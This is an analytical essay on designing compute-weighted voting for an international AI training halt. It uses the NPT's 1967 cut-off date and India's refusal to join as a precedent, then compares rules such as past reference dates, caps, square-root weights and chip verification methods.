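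The United States and the Soviet Union filled in the date when they presented identical drafts on 24 August 1967. The State Department's *Aide Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967) justified the choice to other governments by citing a UN General Assembly resolution of late 1966, which had appealed to all states to avoid any action that might spread nuclear weapons or hamper the treaty while negotiations continued. The date therefore worked like a control date, since governments had received a public warning before it. The Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev notes that the wording never changed afterwards (Timerbaev (1999), in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*). The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, eighteen months after the cut-off date.

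The drafters also chose an event that was hard to fake. A state had to have exploded a device, so a secret stock or an unfinished programme did not count. Shaker points out that a state that had tested in secret before 1967 could still reveal the test later and claim nuclear-weapon state status. But in practice the definition covers only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, the last of them to test, in October 1964. Israel secretly acquired the ability to build a device around 1967, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*. Without a test, it would not have qualified whether it acquired that ability before or after the cut-off.

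Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the US arms control agency, confirmed at a congressional hearing that the definition would exclude any state that became a nuclear power after the date. India tested in 1974 and 1998 and Pakistan in 1998, and neither gained nuclear-weapon-state status under the treaty. Shaker explains that if a state that tested after the date wanted to join, the treaty would treat it as a non-nuclear-weapon state and forbid it to make the weapons it already had, unless the members amended the definition.

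Amending the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state requires a majority of all members, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every member that sits on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Any one of the five nuclear-weapon states can therefore block the addition of new ones. A fisheries council can change its cut-off date just by publishing another notice.

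The NPT's cut-off date removed one reason for testing a bomb, the hope of being recognized as a nuclear-weapon state, but not the others. India and Pakistan still tested, and South Africa built several devices in the 1970s and 1980s without exploding any, then joined the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Governments mostly want nuclear weapons for security or prestige, so the NPT cannot show how well a cut-off works against an incentive that the rule itself creates. Compute-weighted voting would itself create the incentive to hoard chips purely for votes, so a cut-off date set in the past should work better against it.

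### Did the date drive India away?

The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4. India was among the 21 states that abstained, and it refused to sign. Pranab Mukherjee, a later foreign minister, recalled in the upper house of India's parliament (Rajya Sabha, 1995) that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had objected to the treaty as discriminatory. She argued that only nuclear disarmament would remove the discrimination and restore equality between nations.

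India's private papers from April 1968 make it possible to check what the government meant. M. A. Husain, who represented India in the negotiations, listed its main public objections in *NPT and Security Assurances* (Husain, 1968), a top-secret note to the prime minister:

- The treaty did not stop the nuclear powers from building more weapons.
- It had no meaningful link to disarmament.
- It would hamper peaceful uses of nuclear energy.
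- It imposed inspections only on states without nuclear weapons.

The list does not include the 1967 date. Husain also advised the prime minister that the first objection was "purely tactical", because most governments understood the treaty to be about the spread of weapons to new states. He wrote that India's basic objection on peaceful uses was the ban on nuclear explosives for purposes such as engineering. He admitted that nobody could scientifically tell a peaceful explosive from a bomb.

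In *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Haksar, 1968), P. N. Haksar, the prime minister's secretary, added China to the reasons because it was hostile, had nuclear weapons and would not be signing. He did not mention the cut-off date either. He thought it "safe to predict" that amendments strengthening the commitment to disarmament would not go far enough, and told the delegate to vote for them but explain that they fell short.

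The silence about the date is not conclusive. Whatever the government believed, a public complaint that India had missed the deadline would have been awkward, because it would have implied that India wanted to be a nuclear-weapon state when its stated policy was to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. The silence in Husain's note is stronger evidence, since he was frank there about which arguments were tactical.

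In *NPT@50*, A. Vinod Kumar (2020), of an Indian defence research institute, reads the same papers as evidence that India put national interest ahead of its disarmament ideals. He lists the missed cut-off among the ways the treaty harmed India's interests. China kept its weapons and its recognised status without signing anything, while India could join only by giving up the option of building its own weapons. Kumar also finds that India had decided to refuse before the joint American and Soviet draft of March 1968. The cut-off could still have influenced that decision, because it had already appeared in the two countries' identical drafts of August 1967.

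A later cut-off date would probably have made no difference. India's first nuclear test was on 18 May 1974, so it would have been more than four years too late even if the treaty had counted tests up to the day it opened for signature, or up to 5 March 1970, when it took effect. India could have qualified as a nuclear-weapon state only if that category had stayed open indefinitely, which would have rewarded the tests the treaty was meant to prevent.

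Changing the obligations might have mattered more. If the treaty had allowed states without the bomb to carry out peaceful explosions and had put them under the same inspections as the nuclear powers, India would have lost two of its arguments. But Haksar's prediction suggests that the government would have rejected better terms too. It seems that India refused the two-class bargain as a whole, and that the date mattered because it put India permanently in the class with the heavier duties.

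An earlier disagreement over wording hints at India's grievance. The Americans first used the term "non-nuclear states". India's representative objected that some countries had large peaceful programmes and had chosen not to make weapons, and the drafters changed the term to "non-nuclear-weapon states". India saw itself as a country that could have tested but had held back, and a cut-off based on tests gave it no credit for that restraint.

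The link between India's refusal to join and its 1974 explosion, which it called peaceful, is less clear. Kumar calls the link an enigma in a separate chapter. During the negotiations, India had demanded the right to such explosions but said little about how it would use them. Because India stayed out of the treaty, the explosion did not breach it, but nothing in the 1968 papers shows that the cut-off provoked the explosion.

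### Closing the race and fixing the order

Most states accepted the cut-off date. NTI's *NPT Tutorial* counts 191 members, although all but five of them have the weaker status. A country with no prospect of a bomb loses little when the nuclear class is closed, and it gains some assurance that its neighbours will not enter the class either. India, Israel and Pakistan, the holdouts that Timerbaev calls "threshold" nations, were much closer to qualifying. A cut-off date in the past most disadvantages the states that narrowly miss it, and their membership matters most.

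The NPT could survive without the states that refused to join. It took effect once the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states had ratified it, a number that the two superpowers kept low to avoid delay. A halt on AI training could probably do without many small holders of chips but not without China, the second-largest holder. If votes were frozen at Epoch AI's newer compute shares, the United States would have 72%, enough to end the halt alone at a 70% threshold, and China would have 10%. The NPT's 1967 cut-off favoured China, but this one would put it in a position more like India's.

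Latecomers can sometimes get around a cut-off by buying a place. Some Pacific fishing permits can be transferred to newcomers, much as Juhua bought a refrigerant producer that already had quota. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, however, no state could buy nuclear-weapon status. If a compute-weighted body let members trade votes, a latecomer could catch up without adding to the world's stock of chips, but the richest members might then accumulate votes instead of chips.

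Negotiators can also offer an end date to states that a cut-off date leaves behind. In August 1966 Fisher suggested that the NPT should last only five or ten years, with a conference to decide on renewal. He thought this would ease the pressure on potential nuclear states, which feared giving up the weapons for ever. Italy and West Germany also wanted a limited term. The final text set a term of 25 years, after which members would choose between extending the treaty indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods.

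Over those years, the states without nuclear weapons relied on the nuclear powers' promise in Article VI to negotiate towards disarmament. Disputes over whether the nuclear powers were keeping that promise helped prevent agreement on a final document at the 1980, 1990 and 1995 review conferences. At the 1995 conference, the members nevertheless extended the treaty indefinitely and left the 1967 date unchanged. If a government were offered a small share of the votes on the understanding that members would revise the share later, it would have reason to ask who could block the revision.

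## Freezing the date or capping the count for compute votes

The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave no reward for late bomb tests because its cut-off date had passed before the treaty opened for signature. Drafters of a compute-weighted vote could also choose a date that has already passed. Alternatively, they could average holdings over time, limit how many chips count, or give large holdings less than proportional weight. This section compares these rules using the example of 100 units, with 75 in the United States, 15 in China, 5 in the European Union and 5 elsewhere. In each case, China buys enough chips to double its holdings from 15 units to 30 six months before the count. Under plain compute-weighted voting, that purchase raises its share from 15% to 26%, a gain of 11 points.

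### A date that has already passed

If the treaty weights each member's vote by its share of the world's chips on a reference date that had already passed when negotiators announced it, neither China's late purchase nor any American purchase in reply earns votes.

The date has to be well before the announcement, because the negotiators' own governments learn of it first. Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in one quarter of 2025 on little more than suspicion. A margin of a year would exclude most such buying, but not purchases by a government that guessed early that a vote was coming.

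Setting a past date would also lead countries to argue over the date instead of competing to buy chips. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan were traditional supercomputing powers but now play marginal roles in AI supercomputing. They would presumably want an early date. Negotiators could settle the argument by agreeing on a range of past months and drawing one by lot, and countries could not raise their counts by buying more chips.

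The bigger weakness of a fixed reference date is that the count becomes outdated. The table shows how much of the world's chip stock would predate the reference date if the whole stock grew 2.5 times a year (Epoch AI's finding for new capacity), grew 3.3 times a year (Stanford HAI's figure), or doubled every six months (the rate in Gan's model). It assumes that no chips wear out.

| Time since the reference date | Growth of 2.5 times a year | 3.3 times a year | 4 times a year |
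|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| Two years | 16% | 9% | 6% |
| Three years | 6% | 3% | 2% |

Old weights stay accurate if every state's computing power grows at the same pace, but that rarely happens. At the slowest of these rates, the example's 100 units become 625 after two years. A country that held 1 unit on the reference date and received 5% of all chips sold afterwards would have 4.4% of the world's computing power but still cast 1% of the votes. If China received 10% of the new chips, its real share would fall to 10.8% while it kept 15% of the votes. The United States would keep 75% of the votes, enough to end the halt alone at a 70% threshold, however far its real share fell.

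The unit used to measure compute can also become outdated. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a new index that rates hardware for running AI models by its speed, memory and links to other chips. Epoch AI reports that, by a related measure, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Members with newer chips would soon argue that the frozen register undercounted their capacity.

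Regular reviews would keep the weights current, but a review on a known day would again give members a reason to buy chips just before it. To avoid this, the members could review the weights every three years and draw each new reference date by lot from the previous 36 months. China's purchase six months before the review would then have a one-in-six chance of counting. A chip bought soon after the previous review would almost certainly count, so the lottery would discourage a last-minute rush but still reward steady accumulation.

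### Proving what a state held

The records that could prove past holdings are much better for some states than for others.

Sales data are the obvious place to start. Epoch AI estimates how many chips each major designer has sold, then divides them among owners using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*). This works well for the largest buyers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a named company. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of small companies and unknown owners. The total is close to the 20 million H100-equivalents behind the worked example, so that last group amounts to about 17 units.

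Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder and leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. Those chips amount to 5 units, and on Epoch's newer shares 2.9 units would end American control at a 70% threshold. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch has identified the sites of only 15% of the chips, partly because it looked only at very large data centres.

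Trade records are weaker evidence. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (American Enterprise Institute, 2025) points out that trade data cover only products that cross borders, and that South Korea, a leading chipmaker, imports more semiconductors from the United States than it exports there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a similar limit in export filings, which show how many chips an exporter has shipped in total but not how many are at a site now. American rules require inventory logs only from data centres with a special authorisation, which report twice a year.

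The best method would probably start from the present and work backwards. Inspectors count the chips a state has now, subtract those that arrived after the reference date, and add those that left:

past holdings = present holdings − later arrivals + later departures

Manufacturers could make this much easier by supplying the production date for each serial number, since a chip made after the reference date can't count. The chip's model is a rougher check. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its Rubin chips by the end of July 2026, so a state that claimed to hold any that month would be making a false claim. Chips made before the date but transferred afterwards are harder to check. A buyer of used accelerators could claim to have owned them all along, and the body would notice only if the seller had declared them too.

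Physical inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, inspectors were shown non-working replica servers with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers in place of equipment already sent to China, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during a visit. A state that wanted extra votes could use the same trick to inflate its chip count. As a stronger test, the paper suggests powering up the chip and having it identify itself with its unique built-in cryptographic key.

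Random checks would keep this affordable. Avellar and Grunewald propose picking chips by serial number and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American diplomatic office. An international body would need neutral offices, but the sampling would work the same way. If a tenth of the chips a state declared did not exist, 30 random requests would have a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip, whether the state had declared a hundred thousand chips or five million. If only 1% did not exist, a 95% chance would take about 300 requests.

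### Smuggled chips

A cutoff date in the past would pose an unusual problem for China, which may hold many chips that it would rather not explain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used two methods to reach its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. The first counted alleged diversions from legitimate supply chains, almost 300,000 by the end of 2025, and scaled them up for undetected cases, giving a median of about 530,000. The second estimated the volume that resellers handled inside China, giving a median of about 700,000. Epoch says it cannot confidently choose between detection rates of 10% and 80%, which is why the range is so wide.

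If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, the median is 3.3 units. China would then have 10% of the votes if it declared those 3.3 units and 6.9% if it did not, assuming Epoch's newer figure of 10 units for China includes them.

Selling these chips is not illegal within China, according to Epoch, but American law also applies to foreign companies that resell them. A Chinese owner that produced invoices to prove when it acquired its chips would give American prosecutors evidence against its suppliers. The US government would also object that a rule that counted these chips toward votes rewarded violations of its export controls.

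More than one state might claim the same chips. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to reporting that Epoch cites, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed says that it complies with export law. If votes were based on import records, the missing 50,000 or so would count for the country whose data centres were supposed to receive them. If those chips are in China, Beijing could claim them too.

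The body could promise not to share serial numbers with national prosecutors. It could ask manufacturers for the production dates of every chip they have made, so that the request would not reveal which chips are in China. It could also exclude illegally exported chips from everyone's count. The promise would make the register more complete, and the exclusion would be easier for the United States to accept.

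### What tracking can verify now

In 2026, work on export controls brought automatic location checks close to routine use. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to a chip, which replies using its built-in key, and the time the reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. They report that developers have built a rudimentary version for the H100 and that Nvidia is building its own.

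Someone could defeat the method by using fast private lines to make a chip seem closer than it is, or by taking over one of the servers. The method also can't detect chips in transit or in a warehouse, because chips have to be installed and online to reply. A body that counted only chips that replied would therefore leave out crated stockpiles, which a government buying only for votes might otherwise prefer.

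The American semiconductor association said in March 2026 that the tracking requirements in a proposed law, the Chip Security Act, were untested and potentially unworkable. But Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that of course they could do it, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). *Tracking AI Chips*, by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, assessed the available methods. According to Infobae, it concluded that checks by signal were the cheapest option.

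Nvidia has since said it will require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking technology (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). In December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*).

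To use chip tracking, an international body would first have to persuade China to accept a system that an American company runs and an American law requires. Even then, the records would begin only when tracking did, so they couldn't show where a chip was in 2025. Drafters therefore face a trade-off, because a past date protects better against hoarding but is harder to verify than a future one. One compromise is to track chips for a year or more without mentioning votes, then choose a date from within that period. This would work only once, because buyers would then learn to expect it.

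### Averaging over several years

China's refrigerant quotas used average output over three years, and drafters might do the same with compute. An average keeps a state from gaining much by borrowing chips for one day, but it guards only weakly against late buying when the stock grows this fast. If the world's stock doubles every six months, its sizes over the six half-years are in the ratio 1:2:4:8:16:32, so the last half-year supplies 32/63, or just over half, of the average. At Epoch's slower growth rate, it supplies about 39%.

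With six-month doubling, China's purchase would raise its share of average holdings from 15% to 21%, about half the gain it would get if holdings were counted only once, on the last day.

A better average first divides each month's holdings by the world total for that month:

weight = (share in month 1 + share in month 2 + … + share in month 36) / 36

Each month now counts equally, so the last six months make up one sixth of the average. China's purchase raises its share to 26% in those months only, so its average rises by 1.8 points.

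If governments learn about the window before it opens, this average creates a different race, in which they would rush to buy chips as soon as they heard of the rule. A chip bought on the first day counts in all 36 months, including the early ones, when each chip is a much larger share of the world's stock. If that stock doubles every six months, the chip would add 63 times as many votes as one bought six months before the end.

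Averaging works better over a period that has already ended, but the body then has to reconstruct 36 monthly counts for every member and for the whole world. Epoch AI's rough sales estimates start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers, including Huawei, so the earliest three-year period they all cover ends in December 2026.

### Counting at most 30 units

A cap limits how much of a member's stock earns votes. With a cap of 30 units, the United States counts 30 of its 75, and the other members count everything they have. The counted total is 55 units, so the United States has 55% of the votes, China 27%, and the EU and the rest 9% each. Additional American chips earn no votes, which ends the race above the cap. Counting is also easier, since inspectors need only confirm that the United States has at least 30 units.

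A cap gives countries below it more to gain from stockpiling chips. If China doubles its compute, it holds 30 of 70 counted units, or 43%, a gain of almost 16 points compared with 11 without a cap. At a 70% threshold, China needs only 2.1 extra units to block alone, a tenth of the 21.4 it needs without a cap. Those 2.1 units would cost between $21 billion and $34 billion at the data centre prices used earlier. The United States could not respond by buying more for itself, because it is already at the cap.

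The United States could respond through allies if the body credits chips to the country where they are located. American companies would have 45 units that add no votes at home. Moving 12 of them to European data centres would raise the combined American and European share from 64% to 70.1%, enough to end the halt without anyone else's votes. Crediting chips to the owner's home country would prevent this, but it would reopen the argument over chips that Chinese companies own or rent abroad.

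The effect of a cap fixed at 30 units also changes as stocks grow. If China's holdings grew 2.5-fold a year, they would reach the cap in about nine months, and China and the United States would have equal votes. After several years every large holder would be at the cap, and the rule would approach one vote per state. To prevent that, the cap could be set at 30% of the world's stock. China would then need about 2.5 extra units to block a 70% vote, so the steep reward for adding units below the cap would remain.

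A cap is much safer with a past reference date, because no purchase could then change the weights. They would be 55 for the United States, 27 for China, 9 for the EU and 9 for the other states. At a 70% threshold, the United States would need the support of China, or of both the EU and the other states, to restart training. China would need one partner to block. The United States would lose the power it has under plain weighting to end the halt alone, but it could still block any decision by itself.

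### Square-root weights

A gentler way to shrink the largest shares is to give each member votes in proportion to the square root of its holdings. Holdings of 75, 15, 5 and 5 have square roots of 8.66, 3.87, 2.24 and 2.24, which give the United States about 51% of the votes, China 23%, and the EU and the rest 13% each. If China doubles its holdings, its share rises by 6.7 points instead of 11, because each further chip adds fewer votes than the one before. Counting errors also matter less, since overstating a state's holdings by 10% raises its votes by only about 5% before the shares are recalculated.

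However, a country's first chips are worth far more. A country that starts with none and buys one unit would get 5.6% of the votes, compared with 1% under plain weighting. Allies also gain by spreading chips out, because dividing a fixed stock equally among n states multiplies their combined votes by √n. If the EU's 5 units were spread evenly over its 27 member states and each state voted separately, together they would have 44% of the votes and the United States would have 33%.

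The treaty could list its voting members in advance and treat the EU as one, but it could hardly stop a bloc's members from each buying a few chips. A formula that favors small holders more strongly also increases the votes gained by spreading a large stock across several states. With the exponent of 0.95 that the IMF uses, spreading a stock over 27 states raises their combined votes by only 18%, but the American share barely falls.

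### Votes for chips that inspectors can see

Another rule would count only chips that a state has declared and placed under monitoring. This would reward openness and put the burden of proof on the state seeking votes. Scher and colleagues propose forbidding more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about half a million dollars, in one place outside a monitored facility. Granting votes for monitored chips would give states another reason to comply.

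Whether the reward is large enough depends on who is hiding chips and how many. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Smaller sites look like ordinary buildings, and sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out if a state works to hide them. The largest of these would be half a unit. A government that has built a secret site for a secret purpose is unlikely to reveal it for half a percentage point of the vote, unless that government is very close to a threshold.

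The rule also favours the country with more compute. If the United States and China each kept 5 units in military sites closed to inspectors, the counted total would fall from 100 units to 90. The American share would rise from 75% to 78%, because the hidden chips are a small part of its stock. China's share would fall from 15% to 11%, a loss of more than a quarter of its votes.

The rule alone does not prevent late buying, because a new chip counts as soon as its owner declares it. Drafters could count only chips that inspectors have confirmed are switched off. MIRI's draft treaty already provides for such shutdowns where other checks can't show what hardware is doing. Owners could then not use chips that earned votes to break the halt without inspectors noticing, although they would still have the chips if the treaty collapsed. Governments would give up the income from those chips, so the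 cost of each vote would be clear. Location tracking alone could not enforce this, because it shows where a chip is but cannot disable it. Foster has said he will propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced processor to have a valid licence before connecting.

### Weights that ignore chips

The members could also write fixed voting weights into the treaty. If decisions need 70% of the vote, any member with more than 30% can block them, so at most three members can have a veto. Drafters could give the United States 35%, China 31%, the EU 17% and the other states 17%. Both superpowers would have a veto, and restarting training would require both of them and at least one other member. Buying chips after signature would not change the weights, and inspectors would not have to count chips for voting purposes.

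If weights are negotiated and fixed in a table, governments may still stockpile chips beforehand, because a state with more chips can threaten to do more outside the treaty and so demand a larger weight. This incentive should be weaker than under a formula, since the reward is less predictable. Negotiators could weaken it further by announcing early that weights would depend on something else, such as population or economic output, or that the two largest powers would have equal weights. A fixed table would also become outdated, as IMF quotas have, and members that had gained power would ask for a revision that others could block.

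### Limiting the chips themselves

All these rules limit votes but leave states free to buy chips. Even without the voting incentive, a government could buy chips to earn money or to prepare for a collapse of the halt. In Gan's model, a growing stock shortens the time a cheater needs. Slowing that growth requires a separate measure.

Several proposals would limit compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines limits on chip production with a global register and ceilings built into the hardware. The World Economic Forum article on carbon markets proposes capping compute for high-stakes training runs and letting companies trade permits, which would cost less for safer developers. It acknowledges that the EU's carbon market issued too many permits at first and prices crashed. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*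 suggests that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of data centres they may add, with declared sites, chip accounting and inspections. Other nations, which are far behind, could be allowed to build more.

These limits affect a compute-weighted vote even if they were designed for another purpose. Each unit in the example needs about 200 megawatts, at 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents. If the two superpowers stopped building and the rest of the world added 1.4 gigawatts, the American share would fall below 70%. With Epoch's newer shares, less than 0.6 gigawatts would be enough. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the real figures would be lower. An allowance meant to let poorer countries serve their own populations could therefore decide who controls the end of the halt.

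A ceiling on chip production would also make each purchase add more votes, as a chip shortage does. It would slow the build-up that makes a halt dangerous, but unless votes were already frozen, it would give governments more reason to outbid each other for the chips still available. Frozen voting weights would also stay accurate for longer, because countries' shares of compute change slowly when few new chips arrive.

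### The rules compared

The table rates each rule on three tests. The reward for late buying is the number of percentage points China gains by doubling its holdings six months before the count. Acceptability means how acceptable the rule is to states that are behind, including China.

| Rule | Reward for late buying | Ease of verification | Acceptability to states that are behind |
|---|---|---|---|
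| Plain count on an announced future date | 11 points | Fair: inspectors can visit on the day | Mixed: they can catch up if someone sells them chips |
| Frozen past date | None | Hard: relies on sales records and serial numbers | Poor: their low shares become permanent |
| Three-year average of holdings, window still open | 6 points | Hard: needs monthly counts | Mixed: much like a plain count |
| Three-year average of monthly shares, window still open | 1.8 points, but a large reward for buying early | Hardest: also needs the world total each month | Fairly poor: catching up takes years |
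| Cap of 30 units, future date | 16 points | Easier for the largest holder, the same for others | Good: China gets 27% and can buy more |
| Cap of 30 units, past date | None | Hard for all but the largest holder | Fair: China gets 27%, but no one can catch up |
| Square-root weights, future date | 7 points, more for very small holders | Fair: errors matter less, but allies can split holdings | Good: China gets 23% and small holders gain most |
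| Only declared and monitored chips, future date | 11 points | Good: the claimant has to prove its holdings | Mixed: costly for states with secret or smuggled chips |
| Fixed negotiated weights | None after signature | Nothing to verify | Depends on what they can bargain for |
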